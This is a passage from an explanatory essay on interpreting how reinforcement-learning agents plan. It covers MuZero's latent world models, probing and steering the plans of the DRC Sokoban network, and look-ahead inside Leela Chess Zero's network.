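| What the camera shows | barrier down, empty bridge | barrier up, queue of lorries |
| Reward for the bridge | −40 | −40 |
| Reward for the road | −20 | −20 |
| Best route | road | road |

Everything the loss measures is the same on both days, so *h* can map both images to one latent state, say (0.7, −0.2). The search then compares −40 with −20 and takes the road, which is the right choice on both days. Merging the two days also helps the robot learn, because whatever it learns on one applies to the other.

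On Tuesday a customer asks why the robot didn't take the bridge. The bridge was open but had a queue. The robot's latent state doesn't distinguish a queue from a closure, so the most its model supports is "the bridge would have taken 40 minutes". This answer passes the content test, because the robot learned its reward predictions from actual times in minutes, and it also passes the causal and contrast tests. But the latent state behind it fails the content test, so the robot can't explain why the bridge would have taken 40 minutes.

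Sharing a latent state between the two days can lead to worse choices if the robot has more options. Suppose it can wait 5 minutes before setting out, by which time the queue will have cleared. Waiting and then crossing takes 15 minutes on Tuesday and 45 on Monday. With one latent state for both days, the robot has a single estimate for waiting, which is 30 minutes if such days are equally common. It therefore takes the road and wastes 5 minutes on days with a queue. Training would now reduce the loss by giving the two days separate latent states. The distinctions that latent states capture therefore depend on the agent's actions and rewards.

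A latent state can also stand for a situation that never occurs. Suppose the camera is broken and the bridge is closed on half of all days. The robot reaches the bridge after 5 minutes and then has either 5 or 35 minutes to go. The original MuZero's dynamics function always returns the same next state for the same input, so it predicts a single state, and training pushes that state's value towards the average of 20 minutes to go. The total of 25 minutes is correct on average, and the robot rightly prefers the road. But a robot at the bridge is never 20 minutes from the customer, and there is no answer to whether it expected the bridge to be open or closed.

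An engineer can still find out what affected the choice by editing the input. If raising the barrier in the camera image makes the robot take the bridge, then the barrier affected its choice, regardless of what the vector in between means.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) ran tests of this kind on an agent that has a policy and a value function but no separate model. It plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They added and removed the diamond and the pickaxe without changing anything else in the scene. In 95.6% of cases, the value was higher with both than with only one or neither. The value therefore reflects a rule of the game, although the agent trained only on reward. But the agent uses its value function to improve its policy during training,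 not to pick moves, so the result shows something about what the value means but doesn't explain why the agent made a particular move.

### What the latent states contain

MuZero doesn't have to represent the true state of its environment, but its latent states can still reflect it. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to build up enough momentum to climb a hill. The true state is the car's position and velocity, and each latent state had four numbers. When they plotted the latent states, the grid of positions and velocities was still largely recognisable, although bent and stretched so that states of similar value lay close together.

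They then traced one successful drive through the latent space in two ways, first by encoding every real observation with *h*, and then by encoding only the first observation and using *g* to predict the later states. The two paths should have coincided, but they repeatedly ran through different regions of the latent space in different experiments. Almost all the states in a search tree are predicted, so a probe that is accurate on real positions, like those that found chess concepts in AlphaZero, might be wrong about the states in the tree.

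Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, made MuZero's latent states readable by adding a decoder, a network that turns each state back into a picture of the board or screen. They trained the decoder together with MuZero on five games, so the states they studied may contain more information about the picture than plain MuZero's do. The version with a decoder was slightly stronger than plain MuZero at Go and Gomoku, better at Ms. Pacman, and a little worse at Breakout and Pong.

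| Game | Decoded pictures when predicting ahead | Effect of much larger searches |
|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9) | accurate for a few steps, blurry by 20 | stronger play |
| Gomoku | same, with some false stones | stronger play |
| Pong | ball blurry | no change |
| Breakout | ball missing, paddle and blocks blurry | worse play |
| Ms. Pacman | Pacman and ghosts blurry | worse play |

The decoder also did worse on positions from early in training, which no longer came up for the final network. Even a sharp picture needs to be interpreted carefully as an explanation, because the search never uses it. If the decoder draws a stone in the wrong place, the error could be in the latent state or in the decoder, and only an intervention on the latent state could show which.

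### Searching inside a model that makes mistakes

Guei and colleagues used the decoder to look at a search tree from Gomoku, the five-in-a-row game. Some nodes contained illegal moves, such as a stone on an occupied point. Others continued after the game had ended. In one of these, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value correctly still showed a win for Black. Values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game. A line from MuZero's tree may therefore contain illegal moves, whereas AlphaZero's principal variation is always legal because its search follows the game's rules.

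Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well despite the errors in its tree because planning corrects them. A move's estimate is an average over many nodes, and in Go the average of 15 or 30 predicted values was much closer to the truth than a single prediction, probably because some predictions were too high and others too low. They measured this along recorded games as a stand-in for a real tree.

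Averaging doesn't fully correct the model's errors, because it removes only those that point in different directions. In Pong, where predictions tended to err the same way, it made no difference. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the agent played worse with thousands of simulations than with fewer. Explanation is a problem in Go too, because the average behind a move can be sound while the individual lines of play, which are the part a person could follow, are wrong.

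He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurate the model's predictions were. They trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment gave. When the actions came from the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew with length. They then ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose it, and the less likely sequences had larger errors.

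He et al. also let the agents search without the policy network's advice, treating all actions alike. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, but worked with the true model of the environment. The policy network apparently keeps the search close to situations seen in training, where the model is accurate. They suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies, and only to a limited extent by finding better plans.

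Their tasks were small, and MuZero's learned model did better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules.

Still, the errors are most likely to affect answers to "why not X?" questions, because X is usually something the agent was unlikely to do. With AlphaZero, a new search from the rejected move at least uses the correct rules. With MuZero, it goes further into the part of the model with the least training. Suppose the robot rejects a ferry because its model predicts a 28-minute trip, when the ferry really takes 12 minutes. An explanation of the choice has to give the 28-minute prediction, even though someone deciding how to travel needs the actual time. A system that answered from an accurate simulator without saying so would hide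 the mistake that caused the choice.

### Good scores from unfaithful models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set a stricter standard than value equivalence. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Predicting one step ahead from an encoded state must give the same result as letting the world take the step and encoding what follows. And no two states of the world may share a latent state. ("Faithful" here describes how a model matches the world, so a faithful explanation can still report the predictions of an unfaithful model.)

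The robot with one state for Monday and Tuesday breaks the second condition by design, and loses nothing by it. The first condition matters more to someone reading a plan. To measure it, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compare the latent state that a model predicts several steps ahead with the one it infers from what it then observes, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match. They tested three kinds of agent, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks. In one, CartPole, the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright and balance it. Here are some of the results:

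| Agent | Input | Match after 10 steps | Match after 30 steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | exact physical state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | one image and exact velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | exact physical state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | one image and exact velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2, which learns from reward as MuZero does, scored almost as well even when its predictions 30 steps ahead were almost unrelated to what it later observed. LeWM, which learns only to predict and plans afterwards, made much better predictions from images but scored poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and value networks may make up for its model's errors.

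A low match doesn't prove that TD-MPC2's value predictions were wrong, because the predicted states may occupy a different region and still lead to the right values, as with MuZero on MountainCar. It does mean that nobody should describe the agent's choice by decoding step 30 of its plan as if it were an observed scene. The test sequences also came from random actions, and He and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on its agent's own behaviour will score worse on such sequences. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their findings as counterexamples from simple, predictable settings and do not claim that every latent model fails this way.

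### Models that predict pictures

DreamerV3 trains its model to reconstruct what the agent sees, so people can look at the model's predictions. It plans only in a loose sense, because it trains a policy on imagined experience generated by the model, and the policy then chooses actions without a search.

Wenninghoff's *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* describes a prototype that uses these pictures as the explanation. When a user asks about an action, the model predicts the next state, the policy picks an action in it, and the cycle repeats until the model predicts that the agent has reached its goal. The user sees the predicted states as a video. The images are small and blurry, and if the agent walks in a circle, the predicted surroundings have changed by the time it returns. Wenninghoff had planned a user study but had not yet run it.

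Such a film passes the content test because it shows recognisable objects, but it does badly on the causal test because the policy acted before anyone generated the film. It is best treated as a forecast, made with the agent's own model, of what the agent will do. A developer could use it to spot an agent heading for the wrong goal.

### What the world would have had to be like

A user who asks why an agent didn't do something already knows what they wanted it to do. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, therefore show them the situation in which the agent would have done it. They add a reverse world model to DreamerV3, which they train on the same experience with the order of time reversed. The method has two steps:

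1. The ordinary model predicts the state that the user's preferred action would lead to.
2. The reverse model works back from that state and action to the state that should have come before, and draws it.

In the delivery robot example, the user wanted the robot to cross the bridge. The ordinary model predicts that crossing would put the robot on the far bank. The reverse model generates the scene that usually comes before such a crossing, in which the barrier is up. The user can compare this with the real scene and see that the barrier was the problem.

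Singh and colleagues tested this with 70 people, who watched an agent fail at a made-up coffee recipe in four scenarios. In each one, the researchers had moved, removed or blocked an object. Participants had to say what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots, and the explanation group also saw the generated pictures.

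| What had changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The explanation group was also more satisfied, reported more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time. The main result is based on participants' measured performance rather than their own ratings, as it was for the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts.

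However, the reverse model estimates which state probably came before a given action and result, which may differ from the state in which the agent would choose that action. The two match if the training data consist mostly of the agent's deliberate choices, as with a robot that has crossed the bridge only when the barrier was up. If the robot had also tried the bridge at random while learning, the drawing might show the barrier down. One could check this directly by putting the agent in the drawn scene and seeing whether it takes the action.

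The researchers had also trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen so that any change would confuse it. The generated pictures therefore essentially show the original kitchen, and the task becomes spotting the difference between two images. An agent trained in many kitchens would have no single expected scene. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model depends on how well the agent and its ordinary model have learned. They did not test whether users could then change the agent's behaviour by rearranging the room.

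### What would have happened that day

People often ask the related question of how things would have turned out if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model learned from ordinary experience alone can't be used to answer this, however much data it is trained on.

Suppose the robot makes one trip a day. Over the years, trips on each route, the road and the bridge, have taken 10 minutes half the time and 30 minutes the other half. Two explanations fit these records. In one, fog slows both routes on the same days. In the other, traffic shifts between the routes, so a day that is bad for one is good for the other. On a day when the road took 30 minutes, the bridge would have taken 30 minutes in the first case and 10 in the second. More records of single trips can't show which explanation is right, and a model that predicts the average gives 20 minutes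 for the bridge, which is wrong in both cases.

The paper proposes starting from what happened and adding the difference the model predicts between the two actions. Here that gives 30 + (20 − 20) = 30 minutes, which is right for fog but wrong for shifting traffic. The method is justified over short periods if the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and the current do. In four simulated physical systems, it raised the share of variation in true outcomes that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

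This limit matters less than it seems for explaining a choice. The robot chose its route by comparing the two averages, before anyone knew what kind of day it was. Knowing what would have happened that day helps someone tell a bad decision from bad luck, but it doesn't explain why the robot decided as it did.

### Predicting the agent from its plan

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a version of the understanding test with a neural network in place of a person. They measured how much an agent's internal record helps the network predict the agent's behavior. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. MuZero and Thinker search with a learned model, DRC has no separate model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA doesn't plan.

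The predictor's answer counted as correct only if it got all five of the agent's next actions right. Given only the current position and action, it was right about MuZero 40% of the time after training on 50,000 examples. When it also received the sequence of actions that MuZero's search had visited most, it was right 87% of the time. This is a large gain, given that MuZero searches again before every move and can abandon its earlier plan. For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues gave the predictor internal activations instead of a plan, and accuracy improved only moderately.

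Chung and colleagues also trained separate world models for DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent inside its model for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than using MuZero's and Thinker's plans, because the world model was almost perfect. They then made the models worse by shrinking them, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the agent slightly out of place. The order tended to change, as predictions of actions generally lost less accuracy with plans than with simulation. A planner still tends to follow a plan based on a poor model, whereas an agent running inside a poor model meets scenes it has never seen and behaves oddly.

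Simulating an agent can predict its choices very well without explaining them, because it amounts to watching a copy. Someone who sees the copy take the road knows that the robot will take the road, but not why. The plan explains more because it includes at least the winning option among those the search compared.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about MuZero. The predictor was a neural network trained on thousands of examples, and a person might learn less from the same plan. Chung and colleagues had also trained MuZero's model to predict the whole Sokoban screen, so its plan consisted of pictures as well as actions. An ordinary MuZero's plan would still list the actions by name, but the states between them would be latent vectors.

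The extra training didn't harm MuZero's play, and it made the agent's plan useful for predicting something unrelated to reward, which isn't guaranteed with a value-equivalent model. Chung and colleagues coloured one empty square blue in each puzzle, with no effect on the reward, and used the predictor to forecast whether the agent would step on it within five moves. MuZero's plan helped with this prediction. DRC's and IMPALA's activations didn't, probably because those agents didn't need to track the colour to earn reward.

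Training a model to predict more than the planner needs is therefore a fairly easy way to make the agent's plans readable, but it also makes them easier to overinterpret. The plan may correctly show the agent crossing the blue square next, but it would be false to say that the agent went there because the square was blue.

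## A Sokoban player that learned to plan

MuZero has a search and a part that predicts the results of actions, so researchers who want to explain its moves at least know where to look. DRC, one of the agents whose next moves Chung and colleagues tried to predict, has no such built-in parts. It is a single neural network that takes in a picture of a puzzle and outputs a move, and its designers trained it only on reward. If DRC plans, researchers have to find the plan in its activations before they can use it to explain a move.

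### The puzzle and the player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained DRC on puzzles with four boxes. The training was model-free, meaning that it steered the network towards moves that earn reward without teaching it to predict what a move does.

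DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a type of network with a memory. The memory has the same layout as the board, because each of the network's three layers stores a list of numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. At every tick, each layer updates a square's numbers mostly from those of the squares around it.

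Guez and colleagues defined planning by what an agent does, whatever its internal workings. In their view, a planner should cope with situations it has never seen, learn from fairly few examples, and do better with more time to compute. DRC did all three. It solved 99% of new puzzles after a billion training steps, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on boards with seven boxes. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of a harder set of puzzles. The picture doesn't change while the agent waits, so the improvement must come from the extra computation.

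For Dennett, reliable prediction of this kind would be enough to call DRC a planner. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They use this stricter definition because complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

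### Reading a plan off the network

Bush and colleagues began by guessing which concepts a Sokoban planner would need. They chose two, each of which gives every square on the board one of five labels (up, down, left, right or never):

- Agent approach direction: from which side will the agent next step onto this square?
- Box push direction: which way will the agent next push a box off this square?

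Suppose five squares lie in a row, with the agent on square 1, a box on square 3 and a target on square 5. The agent solves this by moving right three times.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent steps on from | never | left | left | left | never |
| Box goes off to | never | never | right | right | never |

The labels describe the future, so the researchers could fill them in only after the agent had finished the puzzle. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from what the network's memory held during play. The simplest probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square.

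Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which rates a probe on each label separately and averages the five results. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers "never" scores at most 0.2. According to Bush's summary, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's direction and above 0.86 for the boxes in every layer. Probes that read the picture of the board instead of a layer scored 0.2 and 0.25.

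That baseline is weaker than it looks, because the comparison probes saw only one square of the picture, or nine at most, which isn't enough to plan a route. But the network's memory of a single square contains that square's part of the route, so the network must have already combined information from across the board.

### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows mostly formed paths from boxes to targets, though some plans had gaps or errors. The paths grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. MCTS, by contrast, only searches forwards from the current state.

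Some plans also changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one puzzle, the arrows first showed a box going along a short corridor to a target. That route would have failed because the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that worked. In another puzzle, two boxes started out with the same target, and one then switched to a different target.

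These examples are selected, and a reader could see more purpose in them than is there. A test on 1,000 puzzles supports them. The agent had to stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, and during that time the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. So the extra time that helps the agent solve puzzles also improves the plan in its memory.

### Making the agent follow another plan

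A probe could detect a plan that has no influence on the agent's moves. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a possible case in language models. The researchers trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations after the first sentence of a story, which animal the model would name in the next sentence. The features the probe relied on failed their test of causal influence on that word, and they concluded that the model was probably not planning.

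Bush and colleagues therefore edited DRC's plan. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent took the short route. A linear probe has a vector for each label, and adding that vector to a square's memory should make the network treat the square as having that label. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction the agent or box should go, until the agent or box had moved that way. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors from untrained, random probes.

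| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the random edits varied enormously, with standard deviations of over 30 points for the agent's route, so some random directions must have worked quite often. The box results are least convincing in the first layer and very strong in the third. It also matters that the researchers marked only the start of the long route in the plan and that, in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest.

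These puzzles were simple and designed for the experiment. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC and tested similar probes on a standard set of hard puzzles. The box probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they used it to change a box's direction at a given moment, they succeeded 49.3% of the time on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three other directions that would not immediately get the box stuck.

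The equivalent figures for the agent's own direction were 7.1% and 20.7%, far below Bush and colleagues' results. This is probably because the agent's path in an ordinary puzzle mostly follows from where the boxes have to go. In Bush and colleagues' puzzles, the agent had a long walk before it reached any box, so its direction was free to vary. For many of the agent's moves, "it went left to get behind the box" is therefore a better explanation than "it went left because it planned to go left".

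### The plan in the network's own parts

The probes show that the network has a plan and uses it, but not how it builds one. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers across the whole board, so it can be drawn as a map. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 "path channels", many of which show where a box or the agent will move in one direction. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box there will go right.

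To check these labels, they erased what a group of channels remembered from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

The plan grows through kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from its neighbours. In the row of five squares, it would work roughly like this:

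1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets put a small positive value in the "right" channel beside the box and beside the target.
2. Extension kernels copy the value along the row, one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two pieces meet. Other, weaker kernels copy it into a different direction's channel, which makes the path turn a corner.
3. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative value. The same kernels carry this back along the path and erase it, which lets another path grow.
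4. If two directions compete on one square, each lowers the other's value until only the stronger survives.

The researchers tested the third step by changing the negative values at a wall to positive ones. The network then planned a route through the wall.

These kernels contain part of a model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push, although nobody designed them to. They are much easier to interpret than MuZero's latent states, since each number belongs to a particular square.

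### What the channels explain

The channel account can explain some things that the probes can't, such as why the agent picked one route over another. The network tends to keep whichever path connects first, rather than comparing lengths. The first to connect is normally the shorter one, because all paths grow at about the same speed, so the agent usually takes the shorter route, which also earns it slightly more reward. To test whether length decides the choice, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two half-finished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

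A second question is how the network handles two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions. Bush and colleagues' labels cover only the next push off a square. A separate group of channels, for moves more than about ten steps away, holds the second push until the first is over.

The account also explains why the 2024 paper's agent solved zigzag puzzles of up to 15 by 15 squares but none larger, however long it waited. The 2025 paper attributes this limit to path values that fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25, although larger factors could make its plans chaotic.

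Editing the channels directly also steers the agent more reliably than using the probes. Edits to the box channels changed its next move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. Edits to the agent channels changed it 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

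The researchers couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. They also can't say when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. They found similar channels and kernels in four more networks that they trained separately, but all had the same design.

### Walking in circles

DRC sometimes walks in a small circle at the start of a puzzle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan in its memory grew by about 2.0 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.4 at similar moments in other puzzles. Making the agent stand still for six steps beforehand removed about 75% of the early circles. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these versions stood still in place of much of the circling.

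The agent therefore circles because its plan isn't ready. This explanation passes the causal test, since giving the agent more time removes most of the circles. But a probe for whether the agent was in a circle scored poorly, which suggests that the network doesn't keep track of its circling. The habit comes from training, which rewarded networks that delayed pushes they couldn't undo, so the plan alone doesn't explain the detour.

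### Does the plan explain the moves?

The evidence for DRC is better on the causal test than for most of the networks described so far. When researchers changed the plan, the agent's behaviour followed, and erasing the path channels ruined its play. The labels also do well on the content test, because they refer to squares, boxes and directions. Together, the probing, erasing and steering experiments meet versions of Harding's three criteria for representation.

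The network's design made this much easier because its memory has a place for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan about that square. The delivery robot's camera network would have no such place for the bridge. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment.

The contrast test gives mixed results. If we want to know why the agent pushed a box down rather than right, the probes can show only that it planned to push down, which leaves the plan itself unexplained. The channels can often also show that the path to the right hit a wall or connected later. There is no explanation yet for why the agent chose one box before another.

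It is also unclear whether DRC compares the consequences of several actions, as a planning agent does by definition. The 2024 paper found no sign that the network gives each plan a value and picks the best, though its researchers had low confidence in this result. The 2025 paper argues that the strength of a path works like a rough value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network ends up following the stronger path. Either way, an explanation like the delivery robot's "25 minutes against 20" would be wrong, because the network stores no such totals.

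The weight change that let the agent solve larger puzzles is good evidence that the researchers' account gives them enough understanding to correct the agent. But they are experts, and these studies didn't test whether ordinary people could use the arrows to predict the agent's moves.

### Did the researchers find only what they were looking for?

Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts before looking inside the network, so their probes could have missed others, as could the probes for chess concepts in AlphaZero. Perhaps the network works with quite different concepts, and the arrows are just a human summary that happens to fit.

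The interventions partly answer this objection. If the arrows were only a summary, adding them to the network's memory would not reliably make the agent carry out a new plan. But the interventions can't show that these concepts are the only or best ones. Indeed, the 2025 study found separate channels for distant moves that Bush and colleagues' labels had missed.

Inspecting every channel depends less on a prior guess than training a probe does, but a person still has to recognise what each channel shows. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features without anyone naming them first. The features they could interpret, such as targets and the agent's next move, all also appeared in single channels. However, they picked out these features by eye, so the method could have produced others they did not recognise.

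The agreement between the studies is reassuring, but they share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Du and Chung (2026) provide a different kind of check in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*. They gave teams of AI agents a trained network and asked whether agents like it form internal plans, but withheld Bush and colleagues' findings and blocked web access. The teams recovered 75.8% of the findings on average and generally probed for similar concepts. They did worse on interventions and missed the bidirectional search.

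This suggests that the concepts were a natural choice and not peculiar to one team. It is not a clean test, because the question already mentioned plans, Chung worked on both papers, and the AI models may have been trained on the original paper. Recall probably doesn't fully explain the result, since other research systems that used the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings.

Even if we agree that the plan is in the path channels, their values could be predictions of where the box will go or strengths of competing options. When two routes are equally good, both appear in the channels at first, and one fades within a few steps. One of those routes is a mistake only if the values are predictions. The steering experiments fit both descriptions, because raising a value would make the agent take that route in either case. The difference matters when reading the channels in the first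 few ticks, because "it is going to push the box down" may be false when "it is considering pushing the box down" is true.

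## A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

When researchers edited the plan in DRC's memory, the agent usually carried out the edited plan. A plan doesn't always have this much control over what a network does. In thousands of positions, the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, works out a winning line and then picks a different move.

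The engine uses its network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, but most of the research here concerns the network alone. Even without search, the network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it stores a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each of its 15 layers, components called attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square separately.

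### Three kinds of evidence for look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which are positions with one winning move. They removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since the latter may not require looking ahead. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

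In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. Jenner and colleagues guessed that a network that looks ahead would store information about this move on h4, the square where the rook lands. They tested this in three ways.

The first was activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other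 squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

Next, they disabled parts of the attention heads. Head 12 in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They also found heads that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they stopped these heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer solutions. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what the piece would do after landing there.

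Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

These results come from positions chosen to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent replies by moving to the square where the first move landed, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other positions. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they don't claim that the network compares several lines, as a planning agent would.

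### Planning or pattern recognition?

Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The fifth move's landing square had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. Probes could still detect the seventh move, but only weakly. The same attention head seems to carry information back from these later moves, mostly in lines that end in checkmate.

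Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This suggests that the network compares alternative lines, but Cruz acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

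The blog post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024) had already argued for pattern matching, suggesting that the network may have learned patterns that span several moves. A player who knows the knight sacrifice on g6 checks that the rook can reach h4 because the pattern requires it, without calculating anything. If the network works the same way, disturbing the information on h4 would harm its choice just as much as if it were looking ahead.

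To test this, p.b. used 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move. The network chose the right first move in just over half of them. It did better on longer checkmates than on shorter ones, although longer ones should be harder to calculate. The network's value output gave White about a 40% chance of winning in the checkmate problems the network solved and 30% in those it didn't. A player who had found a forced checkmate would be almost certain of winning.

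The result about length is weak evidence because, as p.b. points out, composers of short problems tend to choose surprising first moves. The win estimates are better evidence, but the value output is trained to predict the results of games, including games in which the winning side later makes a mistake. It can therefore be well below 100% even when the policy output favours the winning move. The test makes it unlikely that the network calculates as a person does, but it doesn't show that the network makes no use of future moves.

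Information about the rook on h4 affects Leela's move whether the network calculates or recognises a long pattern, so the distinction matters less for explaining its choice than it may seem. It is harder to tell whether that information decides the move.

### Reading out a move at every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the network favours at each stage of its computation. They used the logit lens, which leaves out everything the later layers add and passes the unfinished activations to the part of the network that outputs moves. This method doesn't need a trained probe, which could learn an answer that the network doesn't have.

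The moves read out from the network's layers make sense even in early layers, which tend to favour captures. In a tournament between the layers, the first layer had a rating of 609, the second-to-last 1,670 and the complete network 2,268. But the network sometimes finds the solution to a puzzle in an earlier layer and then plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles".

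In one example, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the network's probabilities for this move and its top two alternatives. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
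| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

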